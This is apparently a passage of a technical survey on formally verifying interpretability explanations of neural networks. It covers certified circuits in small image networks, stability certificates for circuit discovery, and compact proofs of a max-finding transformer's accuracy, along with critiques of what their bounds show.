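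Suppose a network needs component a, and also needs either b or c. Its minimal blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}, and the minimum hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are the smallest circuits that work. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers are often fast. The algorithm tests all single components, then pairs, then triples, and computes a minimum hitting set after each round. If the verifier certifies that set as a circuit, no smaller circuit exists. If not, the set's size is still a lower bound on the size of any circuit that works.

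All of this relies on monotonicity. In the Boolean network, each of v1 to v5 is a blocking set by itself, so the minimum hitting set is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. That set passes the faithfulness check, so the algorithm would return it as the smallest possible circuit, even though v1 alone is enough.

Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 images of handwritten digits, using a network with 34 units. Testing every group of up to three units can take 34 + 561 + 5,984 = 6,579 queries per image, which they spread over 14 parallel workers. No circuit from the one-pass search was smaller than the lower bound for its image, and some matched it, as one would expect if the property were monotonic on that network. The sufficient condition cannot guarantee monotonicity here, however, because the units are in three successive layers. They excluded one further case from the results because the procedure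 returned an empty circuit.

### How hard the problem is in general

Checking that a single component is removable can already be as hard as 3-SAT. Take the clause units from the earlier encoding, each of which is 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true, and let the network's output be one more unit:

u = ReLU(1 − sum of the clause units)

On inputs of zeros and ones, u is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing u with 0 is harmless on all of these inputs exactly when the formula has no solution.

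If the claim is restricted to one input, each check takes a single run, but searching for a circuit remains hard. If a network adds up the contributions of its hidden units, removing a group of units leaves the output unchanged when their contributions sum to zero. When the contributions are integers, deciding whether such a group exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse many such questions for plain feedforward networks. They prove that many are intractable, that many stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are kept small, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Some more modest questions are feasible, including the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, a notion they introduce. The intractability results,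 like those for verification itself, concern only the worst case.

### Certified circuits in four image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), another classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), a third recognises German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the last steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components are single units in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. For each network, they ran the search on at least 100 batches of three images and got one circuit per batch. Each circuit therefore describes how the network handles three particular images and inputs close to them, rather than how it recognises a 7 in general.

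The baseline used the same search but checked each removal only on the three images. The certified version used α,β-CROWN, with up to 45 seconds of splitting per query. Both set components outside the circuit to zero. The verifier then checked whether the baseline's circuits stayed within the tolerance over the boxes around the images.

| Images | Components | Baseline: size | Baseline: circuits that held | Certified: size | Certified: time |
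|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits passed the evaluation, as expected, because the search enforces the same criterion. The informative results are how often the baseline failed and how much extra size and time it took to avoid those failures. The certified circuits were only 2% to 26% larger, but they took much longer to find. The baseline needed about a third of a second or less per circuit on average, and on CIFAR-10 the time rose from 0.23 seconds to almost 50 minutes.

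The baseline is also weak. Its search used no perturbed images and the same tolerance as the evaluation, so it could remove components until no margin was left. Hadad and colleagues did not test a baseline that samples or searches for bad inputs inside the box, or one that uses a stricter tolerance during the search. Either would run much faster than certification, and its circuits would probably hold more often than the tested baseline's, though without a proof.

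These networks are continuous, so a circuit that is strictly within the tolerance at an image stays within it in some small enough box around that image. Their statement that even infinitesimal perturbations break sampled circuits is therefore too strong. On the digits, 46% of the baseline's circuits held when each pixel could change by 0.005, 19% at 0.01, and none at 0.05. Over the same range, certified circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 available units. A circuit certified over a wider region is thus less compact, and so less worth reading.

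On the digits, the two methods selected mostly the same units. At a radius of 0.01, the certified circuit had an average of 4.1 units that the baseline circuit lacked, while the baseline circuit had only 0.8 that the certified one lacked. Sampling missed a few units that matter only when the image changes. For one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit had an extra first-layer filter that responded strongly to the area under the bird, where most of the perturbation was. The three shared filters gave negative or near-zero responses there. Hadad and colleagues offer this single image only as an illustration.

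What the certificates cover depends on how one compares outputs. Although the definitions allow whole output vectors, the main experiments with classifiers constrain only the logit of the correct class. A certified circuit could therefore rank a different class first if that class's logit rose. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried two other criteria:

| What must stay close | Baseline: size | Baseline: circuits that held | Certified: size |
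|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit, within 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Lead over the original runner-up, at least half kept | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| All ten logits, within 4 | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

A circuit that only has to keep the correct digit's logit above its closest rival's needs about a third of the network, while one that has to track every logit needs most of it, even with twice the tolerance. The size of a certified circuit, such as 12 units, therefore means little unless the report also states which criterion the circuit satisfies.

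#### Results for patching

The patching experiments compare two kinds of circuit. One kind was found by a search that set the components outside the circuit to zero or to their average over 100 training images. The other was certified against every patch from a region around the image.

| Images | Zero: size | Zero: held | Average: size | Average: held | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
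| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The percentages exclude circuits whose final check timed out. This hardly matters for the input tests, where 1% to 5% of cases timed out, but here 12% did on the digits and 31% on CIFAR-10. If those checks had finished, the share for zero patching on CIFAR-10 could have been anywhere from about 32% to 63%.

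On the digits, the certified circuits are smaller than the others because their patches come from slightly altered copies of the same image. Such patches keep the outside components near their original values, whereas zero or an average over many images can be far from those values, so the certified test is not really stricter. At a radius of 0.005 the certified circuits shrink to 11.3 units, and as the radius approaches zero even the empty circuit would pass, since patching a network with its own activations changes nothing. A patching certificate over a small region proves only that small variations in the outside components do not matter, whereas people usually want to learn whether the information those components carry about the image is irrelevant. Proving that would require patches from a region that includes images of other classes, and verification over such a region is much harder.

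Timeouts can also keep these circuits from being minimal. As with input features, some components in a certified circuit may be there only because a proof took too long.

### Stability when the examples change

A different kind of certificate concerns the examples from which researchers find a circuit. If they replace a few photographs of crocodiles with other photographs of crocodiles, a search may return a different circuit, and it is then unclear whether either one has anything to do with crocodiles in general. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a guarantee against such changes that works with any search method:

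1. Make many reduced copies of the dataset, dropping each example from each copy with a fixed probability p.
2. Run the search on every copy and count how often it includes each component.
3. Include a component if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of votes against it does, and otherwise abstain. Components in the last group stay out of the circuit.

The decisions survive any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where:

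r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image networks they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. If someone adds one example, 60% of the reduced copies drop it and so match copies of the original dataset. Only the other 40% can vote differently, so a component with over 95% of the votes keeps over 55%, which is still a majority. With two new examples, only 36% of copies drop both, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. Larger values of r require deleting more examples. Anani and colleagues report values of up to 59 on larger datasets, which by the formula means dropping more than 98.8% of the examples from every copy.

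They guarantee that the decision itself stays the same, but the argument above supports a weaker guarantee. A component that gets a vote from every copy of the original dataset could fall to 60% of the votes after one insertion. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would abstain. The argument does show that a component cannot switch from included to excluded. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because it relies on votes from 1,000 random copies.

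The method doesn't require analyzing the network's arithmetic, so it applies to much larger models than a verifier can handle. Anani and colleagues reused computations across copies, which kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the GPT-2 task with two names, EAP-IG, a search that scores connections using gradients, needed 30% of the connections to reach 100% accuracy, while the certified version needed 12.9%. On a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, the figures were 4% and 1%. They tuned p and τ separately for each language task and report the best setting, so part of this reduction may come from the tuning.

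On images, the certified circuits were more accurate than the network they came from. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, certified circuits from an ImageNet classifier recognised 95% of the images of the relevant class, compared with 83% for circuits found by the ordinary search and 78% for the full network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes spurious components and keeps those that represent the concept.

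The same numbers are less encouraging as evidence about how the network works. The score covers only images of the class for which the circuit was found, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that is right 94% of the time where the network is right 7% of the time does not match the network's behaviour. For the class "digital watch", the components in the circuit respond to dials and watch faces, and many of those on which the procedure abstained respond to hands and wrists. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an accurate explanation should include them.

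Anani and colleagues contrast their guarantee with Hadad and colleagues' guarantee, which covers a fixed circuit over a continuous range of inputs but only on small networks. Neither guarantee implies the other. A search that returned the same arbitrary components for every dataset would be perfectly stable, yet the resulting circuit could disagree with the network on every input. And a circuit proven to agree with the network around three images might change completely if the search started from three others.

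## Turning a mechanistic explanation into a proof of accuracy

Gross and colleagues used the mechanism of their transformer, which outputs the largest of four numbers, to write a proof of its accuracy, whereas the verifier that certified the image networks uses no information about how those networks work. Their proof takes far less computation than running the transformer on every input. They call such a proof *compact*, and propose using its length and the strength of its bound on accuracy to measure how well someone understands the network.

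### How the transformer finds the maximum

Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the transformer from different random starting points. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible ones. The copies average 99.92% accuracy on the full set. The researchers interpreted one copy by hand, then checked that the same description fitted the rest.

To make the account of attending to the largest number and copying it precise, they separated the effects of the numbers from the effects of their positions, which turns the whole network into five tables:

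| Table | Entries | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score, by number | 64 × 64 | the score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to |
| Attention score, by position | 64 × 4 | entries average about 0.3 in size |
| Effect on logits, by number | 64 × 64 | attending to a number raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than the average other logit |
| Effect on logits, by position | 4 × 64 | negligible |
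| Direct path | 64 × 64 | entries average about 2.5 in size |

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a step of 1.24 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.44. If the largest number is 40 and the others are 35 or less, the 40 gets over 99% of the attention. If the others are all 39, it gets only 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) = 53%. With average values in the copying table, the logit of 40 is then about 1.5 higher than the logit of 39, a gap small enough for the direct path to reverse. Errors should therefore occur mostly on near-ties. Copying is also unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

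Gross and colleagues used a *singular value decomposition* to confirm that the score barely depends on the number at the reading position. This breaks the 64 × 64 score table into a sum of simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row. The largest is about 620 times the size of the next. Its column is almost constant and its row rises steadily, so 64 increasing numbers nearly describe all 4,096 scores.

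### The two parts of the proof

Each theorem states that a model's expected accuracy is at least b when every sequence is equally likely. The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by people, that for any setting of the weights, a computation C outputs a number no greater than the accuracy of the network with those weights. The second is a record of running C on the weights of one trained model, which outputs b.

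The argument covers every setting of the weights, so a mistaken belief about the network cannot lead to a false theorem. If someone designs C on the assumption that the head attends to larger numbers, and in some model it doesn't, C will output a low accuracy bound for that model, perhaps 0, and the theorem will be true but useless. The explanation helps the researcher choose a computation that takes few steps and still outputs a high bound.

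Gross and colleagues measure the *length* of a proof by how long C runs. They leave the general argument out of this measure because the list of weights alone is longer than any reasonable argument would be. They report how the run length grows with vocabulary size and sequence length, and estimate the number of arithmetic operations for the actual models. *Tightness* is b divided by the true accuracy, so a proof that recovers the exact accuracy scores 1.

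The simplest choice of C is brute force, which runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences and counts the right answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The general argument is then one line, because C outputs the accuracy by definition.

### Worst-casing by hand

The shorter proofs group sequences together and check only the worst member of each group. A simplified version of the task shows why this gives a valid bound. In this version, the numbers run from 0 to 3, each step up triples the attention weight, and positions and the direct path are left out. For the sequences (3, a, b, 0), where a and b can each be 0, 1 or 2, the right answer is 3. Suppose 2 is the only wrong answer that ever comes close.

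The "push" in the table below is how much attending to each number raises the logit of 2 relative to the logit of 3. The values are invented, and they make copying much less reliable than in the trained models so that the example includes a failure.

| Number | Attention weight | Push towards 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | −10 | −270 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 126 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

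The head averages the pushes using the attention weights, and the model is right when this average is negative. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change the sign, so it's enough to multiply each push by its weight and add the products. The fixed 3 and 0 give −270 + 20 = −250, so the model is right if the products for a and b add up to less than 250.

The two unknown positions, a and b, contribute separately to this sum, so whatever set of numbers they come from, the worst case has the same number in both. It is therefore enough to test (3, 0, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 2, 0), whose totals are −210, −226 and +2. The last one fails. Since the first two pass, all four sequences in which a and b are each 0 or 1 pass, and C can count them as right.

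The model gets eight of the nine pairs right, because a single 2 causes no error when paired with a 0 or a 1. The computation doesn't count those four mixed pairs because it excludes every pair containing a 2. Its result of four out of nine is therefore a valid but loose lower bound on the model's accuracy.

Another shortcut is to check 0 and 1 together. The largest weight in this pair is 3 and the largest push is 20. Neither number has both, but neither can contribute more than 3 × 20 = 60. The total is therefore at most −250 + 2 × 60 = −130, so one test covers all four sequences. If the group included 2, the limit on each contribution would be 9 × 20 = 180, the total could be as high as +110, and the test would fail. This shortcut works only for numbers well below the maximum.

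### From 16.8 million sequences to three numbers at a time

The first compact proof applies the argument about repeated numbers to the trained models. Gross and colleagues prove that checking *pure* sequences is enough. These contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the final number (at whose position the model outputs its answer), and one other. They call this the *cubic* proof because the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

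For each possible maximum and final number, C goes through the cases in which one, two or three of the remaining positions hold a number smaller than the maximum. In each case it tests every candidate for the third number. If n candidates pass and two positions are free, C counts n² combinations as right, multiplied by the number of ways to arrange them. C therefore covers all 16,777,216 sequences with 178,816 tests. Each test is also quick, because C computes the five tables once and then looks up values in them.

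Positions have some effect in the trained models, so C assumes the worst order for each test. It also adds the largest effect that any position could have on the logits, whether or not the head attends there. A weighted average is at its worst when all the weight goes on the worst item, so if the proof put no limits on attention, the worst case would be a head that puts no weight on the maximum, and the bound would be 0%. Most of the mathematics in the cubic proof therefore limits the attention weights to something close to what real sequences can produce.

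The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. Because C checks each group of sequences separately, it records which groups the bound relies on. Someone who expects a different mix of inputs can reweight the groups to get a new bound without a new argument.

### Using more of the mechanism

To shorten the proof further, C must avoid looping over three numbers at once. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of such *sub-cubic* proofs, bringing the total to 102 strategies with brute force and the cubic proof. The sub-cubic proofs all treat numbers well below the maximum as interchangeable. This is reasonable for a head that gives such numbers almost no attention, whatever it would copy from them.

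The shortcut doesn't cover sequences with another number just below the maximum, so C counts them as wrong, which lowers the bound substantially. If C did this whenever another number was within five of the maximum but not equal to it, even a perfect model could not get a bound above 72%, because only about 59⁴ of the 64⁴ sequences would remain. A bound of around 70% therefore doesn't mean that the explanation fails on 30% of the inputs.

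Another trick depends on knowing which quantities hardly vary. Suppose that a total is the sum of two terms, f and g, which both depend on y, and that g also depends slightly on z:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 10, give or take 1 |
| y = 1 | 10 | 0, give or take 1 |

The sum f + g is never below 9, but minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g. If the computation first moves the average of g for each y into f, the f term is always 10 and the remainder of g is at least −1, so the bound rises to 9. This rearrangement doubles the average bound from the basic sub-cubic proof with almost no extra computation.

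The remaining variants mostly replace a table with a simpler one and bound the difference. For example, since one direction accounts for nearly all of the score table, C can use that direction and add a worst-case allowance for the rest. The table below gives averages over the 151 models. Gross and colleagues round the number of operations to the nearest power of 2. The last column is explained later.

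| Proof | Operations | Bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the rearrangement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| One direction for the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper allowance for the rest | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof removes all but a tiny fraction of the work. The sub-cubic proof removes about fifteen-sixteenths of what is left, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. The last two proofs use more of the mechanism but aren't any shorter at this size. They would be shorter only in models with more numbers or wider internal vectors.

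Compact proofs become more useful when brute force is impossible. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, and reused the same strategies. For sequences of numbers from 0 to 63, the results were:

| Length of sequence | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Accuracy of always answering 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
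| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% | 27.0% |

For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes. The bounds for the longer tasks are proven, but their tightness is an estimate because the true accuracy is known only from samples (about 99.5% for twenty numbers).

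The last column is simple arithmetic. With twenty numbers, the maximum is 63 in 27% of cases, so a very short proof could establish 27% accuracy for a network that always answers 63. A bound is more informative when compared with this baseline as well as with the true accuracy.

### Pessimal ablation

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as *pessimal ablation*, which sets the parts of a network outside an explanation to whichever of their possible values hurts performance most, rather than to zero or an average. In the sub-cubic proofs, for instance, the direct path depends on the final number in the sequence. This dependence is unimportant according to the explanation, so C replaces the path's real contribution to each wrong answer with the largest one that any final number could produce.

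The exclusive-or network, y = h1 − 2·h2 with the threshold at ½, shows how much stricter this is. Suppose that an explanation covers only h1. Setting h2 to zero gave just one wrong answer, but under pessimal ablation h2 can take whichever value between 0 and 1 does the most damage at each corner:

| Input | h1 | Worst h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | any | 0 or less | 0, right |
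| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, wrong |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, wrong |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1, wrong |

The proof establishes the correct output at only one of the four corners, so the lower bound on accuracy is 25%. The true accuracy is 100%, and the gap shows that h1 alone explains little of the network's behavior.

Unlike this 25%, the score from an ordinary ablation is not a guaranteed lower bound on the original network's accuracy. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that position doesn't matter for attention in these models, but the ablated score slightly overstates the original accuracy.

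Pessimal ablation can also underrate an explanation. Small, irregular parts of a network rarely all have their worst possible effect at once, but the proof must assume they do unless we can show they can't.

### Length and tightness as measures of understanding

To compare proof length with understanding, Gross and colleagues measure understanding with *unexplained dimensionality*, the count of free numbers that still have to be looked up to complete a proof because they can't be predicted from its argument.

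Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ sequences, for a total of 64⁵ = 2³⁰ free numbers. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the five tables, which total 3 × 4,096 + 2 × 256 = 12,800, or about 2¹⁴. Proofs that use one direction for the attention scores need even fewer.

Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions took fewer operations. Some of this correlation is by construction, since a computation that looks up more free numbers will usually take more steps. The count of unexplained dimensions also doesn't reflect whether a table has an understandable pattern. The copying table has its largest values on the diagonal, but whenever a proof looks up its entries, it counts as 4,096 dimensions, the same as a table of random numbers of that size.

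Gross and colleagues shortened the part of the proof about attention, but found no way to bound the copying table without multiplying out the matrices behind it. They connect this with a gap in their explanation, which describes what the table does but not how matrices with only 32 internal dimensions copy 64 different numbers. A proof can also point to a fact about the network. Replacing every row of the direct path with the average row barely changed the bounds, so they concluded that the direct path hardly depends on the final number. However, they say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

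They also tested whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that one direction describes the attention scores, which is nearly true in every model but truer in some than in others. The ratio of the first direction's size to the second's measures how accurate this assumption is. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, tightness rose with this ratio, which accounted for 41% of the variation between models. The effect was modest. The ratio averages 620 and varies between models by about 130 on either side, and on the fitted line an increase of 130 goes with a gain of 2.6 percentage points in tightness. In the models with longer sequences or more numbers, the ratio accounted for 22% to 42% of the variation in tightness.

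This comparison holds the type of proof fixed. Across all the strategies together, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have *worse* bounds. Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups removes or reverses a trend found within each one. An explanation compresses the network, which loses information unless the network is as simple as the explanation. A researcher ranking explanations by the tightness of their bounds therefore has to compare proofs of similar length.

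### Whether a good bound means a good explanation

Philosophers of science have long discussed what makes one explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply four of their accounts to interpretability and conclude that compact proofs are a promising way to judge explanations, because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. (The endorsement is not entirely independent, since Jaburi supplied the text of one proof in Gross and colleagues' paper.)

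They first ask whether an explanation is valid at all. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, give an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. The full record of a network's arithmetic on an input meets all four conditions, and it is also a formal proof of the output. Nobody would call it a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fault it on the three qualities that they consider most important:

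- **Simplicity:** it doesn't compress the network at all.
- **Fruitfulness:** it predicts nothing about inputs that weren't in the record.
- **Being hard to vary:** small changes to single weights would usually make no difference to performance, so most details aren't doing any work.

Brute force also fails to show understanding, even though its bound is perfectly tight, so tightness alone doesn't measure understanding. Measuring proof length as well rules out brute force, but not everything that should be ruled out.

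The cubic proof, for example, relies on the model having a single attention head and on order mattering little. It never uses the fact that the head attends to larger numbers or that it copies what it attends to. The same argument, with "smallest" in place of "largest", should work about as well for a transformer that reports the minimum, and Gross and colleagues say that their theorems apply generally to tasks of picking out an element. The cubic proof therefore achieves the best bound of any of their compact proofs, 95.3%, while assuming almost none of the mechanism. A reader who had only the certificate would know that the model is accurate but not how it finds the maximum.

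A proof that uses a mechanism may not settle how to describe it. For the exclusive-or network, checking the input sums 0, 1 and 2 is shorter than checking all four corners and gives an equally tight bound. But this proof fits both earlier readings of h1, as "x1 or x2" and as the number of ones, because it uses only a symmetry that both readings share.

It is harder to construct a short proof that relies on a *false* account, in the sense that the computation needs the account to be true. If the attention scores were not close to a single direction, the allowance for the rest would grow and the bound would fall. A false statement can remain in the proof only where the computation doesn't use it. For example, someone could attach a story about how the model represents numbers to the cubic proof without changing its length or its bound.

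This suggests a way to use proofs that is closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by "hard to vary". They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change would improve its accuracy after subtracting a penalty for complexity. One can test a proof by removing one premise at a time. If the bound stays the same, the premise contributed nothing to it. The rearrangement in the sub-cubic proof passes this test, since removing it halves the bound, and it works only because some of the tables hardly vary along one axis. A direct control would be to write proofs from deliberately wrong explanations of the same model and see how good a bound they reach at the same length.

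Proof length, counted in operations, also measures only one kind of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three others: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They say that the field has not settled on a definition. A brute-force proof takes a few lines to program but 2⁴⁷ operations to run. The compact proofs run quickly, but their programs are longer, their general arguments take pages of theorems that the operation count leaves out, and they still start from all 8,320 weights. They save computation, which may or may not make the network easier for a person to understand.

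The evidence for fruitfulness is better. The researchers interpreted one model, and the proof strategies also worked for 150 others, then for models with sequences up to five times as long. Each of those models had its own weights and could have learned something different. An explanation that relied on one network's quirks would probably have produced poor bounds for the rest.

Proofs have also helped where explanations conflicted. Two earlier research teams had studied networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group (for example, to work out which single move has the same effect as two moves of a square done in succession). According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, both explanations looked valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found internal structure that both had missed, replaced the two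 explanations with a single account, and tested it with compact proofs. The proofs supported the account for a large fraction of the models. Many, though not all, of the models without a useful bound turned out on inspection not to fit the account. A failed bound is therefore a reason to check the explanation, but it doesn't by itself show whether the explanation is wrong or the worst-case assumptions were too pessimistic.

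## Dealing with the parts an explanation leaves out

No explanation of a trained network accounts for all of its weights. The remainder is usually many small terms with no pattern a researcher can use, which Gross and colleagues call *structureless noise*. These terms mostly cancel when the network runs, but a proof that cannot show why they cancel has to allow for the possibility that they add up.

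### Small errors that add and multiply

Suppose the right answer's logit leads the next highest by 5, and an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of which raises or lowers that lead by 0.1. If the directions are random and independent, the terms typically add up to about √100 × 0.1 = 1, and they eliminate the lead in about 3 cases in 10 million. In the worst case, all the terms lower the lead, by 10 in total, so a proof that uses only their size can't guarantee the answer.

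The gap between worst-case and typical error grows with each layer. For example, a layer might multiply 100 activations by a 100 × 100 table of weights, each 0.1 or −0.1 at random. If every activation carries an error of size e with a random sign, the output errors are also typically of size e, but the worst case for each output is 100 × 0.1 × e = 10e. After four such layers, the typical error is still about e, while a bound computed layer by layer has grown to 10,000e.

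Multiplying the four tables together first would avoid most of this growth. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sums, so the entries of the product average only about 0.08 in size and the worst case drops to about 8e. But multiplying two such tables takes 100 times as much computation as passing one list of bounds through a table, and the shortcut doesn't work if there is a ReLU between the layers.

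In Gross and colleagues' maximum-finding transformer, the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and one direction describes the finished table almost perfectly. To avoid multiplying the matrices, they tried approximating each one by a single direction and assuming the worst about how the remainders combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

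A crude bound on the leftover can make a proof useless even when the leftover is small. The table below shows average accuracy bounds for proofs that replace one or both of the transformer's tables with a few main directions, found by singular value decomposition. The sharper of the two methods for bounding the leftover uses the sizes of the entries in the matrices that produce it to limit how much the entries in a row can differ. The other method uses only the leftover's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector.

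| Simplified table | Sharper limit | Singular values only |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Direct path | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 61.0% | 0.0003% |

All six proofs take about 2²¹ or 2²² operations, so the lower bounds don't save much time. A bound of 0.0003% covers about 57 of the 16,777,216 sequences, fewer than the 64 that repeat one number four times.

A bound based on the largest singular value can be much too loose. Suppose the direct path were a 64 × 64 table with every entry randomly set to 2.5 or −2.5. Two entries in the same row would differ by at most 5, well below the average lead of 21.7 that copying gives the right logit. But the table's largest singular value would be about 40, which guarantees only that two entries in a row differ by at most √2 × 40, or about 57, enough to change the answer.

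### Rival explanations of the same networks

A better explanation leaves less to bound, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* uses this to compare three accounts of the same networks. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 account, the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that its hidden units instead detect sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that send a given object to a given place.

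In the newer account, the network stores a small set of vectors, and each rearrangement only shuffles these vectors among themselves. The main example has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network has hidden units for every pair.

The simplest part of the mechanism needs only two hidden units. Let s be 1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. For inputs x and y, this part gives each possible answer z the score:

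s(z) · (1 − ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) − ReLU(s(y) − s(x)))

If x and y are both even or both odd, the bracket is 1 and even answers score higher. Otherwise it is −1 and odd answers score higher, so this part of the network computes an exclusive-or. The score always equals s(x)·s(y)·s(z), so it depends only on how z compares with the right answer.

The other parts have the same symmetry, which shortens the proof. In an idealised network built from the explanation, the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 (120 × 120) pairs of inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's output can differ from the idealised one's, and counts a pair as right only if a difference within that bound could not eliminate the margin.

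These proofs ran three times faster than checking every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier accounts alone. This supports the newer account but does not refute the earlier ones, since the same team wrote all the proofs and someone else might find a better proof based on an earlier account. The speedup is also small, because 14,400 inputs are easy to check directly.

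### A layer that computes an integral

In networks that do modular addition, the feedforward layer is the hard part to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, interpret the layer's ReLU units as rectangles that approximate the area under a curve.

A simplified layer shows the idea. These networks represent numbers as angles, like hours on a clock. Suppose that the layer receives half the angle of the sum, φ, and has to produce the cosine of the full angle, 2φ. Its n units have offsets θ spaced evenly around the circle. Each computes ReLU(cos(θ + φ)), and the output adds up these values with weights cos(2θ), multiplied by the spacing 2π/n. As n grows, the sum approaches an integral with a known value:

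∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ))·cos(2θ) dθ = ⅔·cos(2φ), over the full circle

At φ = 0, the exact value is 0.667. Eight units give 0.785, sixteen give 0.693 and thirty-two give 0.673. The error now has structure, because the theory of integration predicts how it shrinks as the rectangles get narrower, and we can bound it without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

Yip and colleagues aimed to compute a non-vacuous bound on the layer's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* reports that they used the integral to compute error bounds in linear time. Bounding one layer's error is a more limited result than bounding the whole network's accuracy, but feedforward layers were the main obstacle to shorter proofs about small transformers.

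### Proofs from learned features

Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate a proof from features that a program learns. The program is a *crosscoder*, which describes the activations in many layers at once as combinations of features from a common list. The proof follows the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction through the network:

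error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

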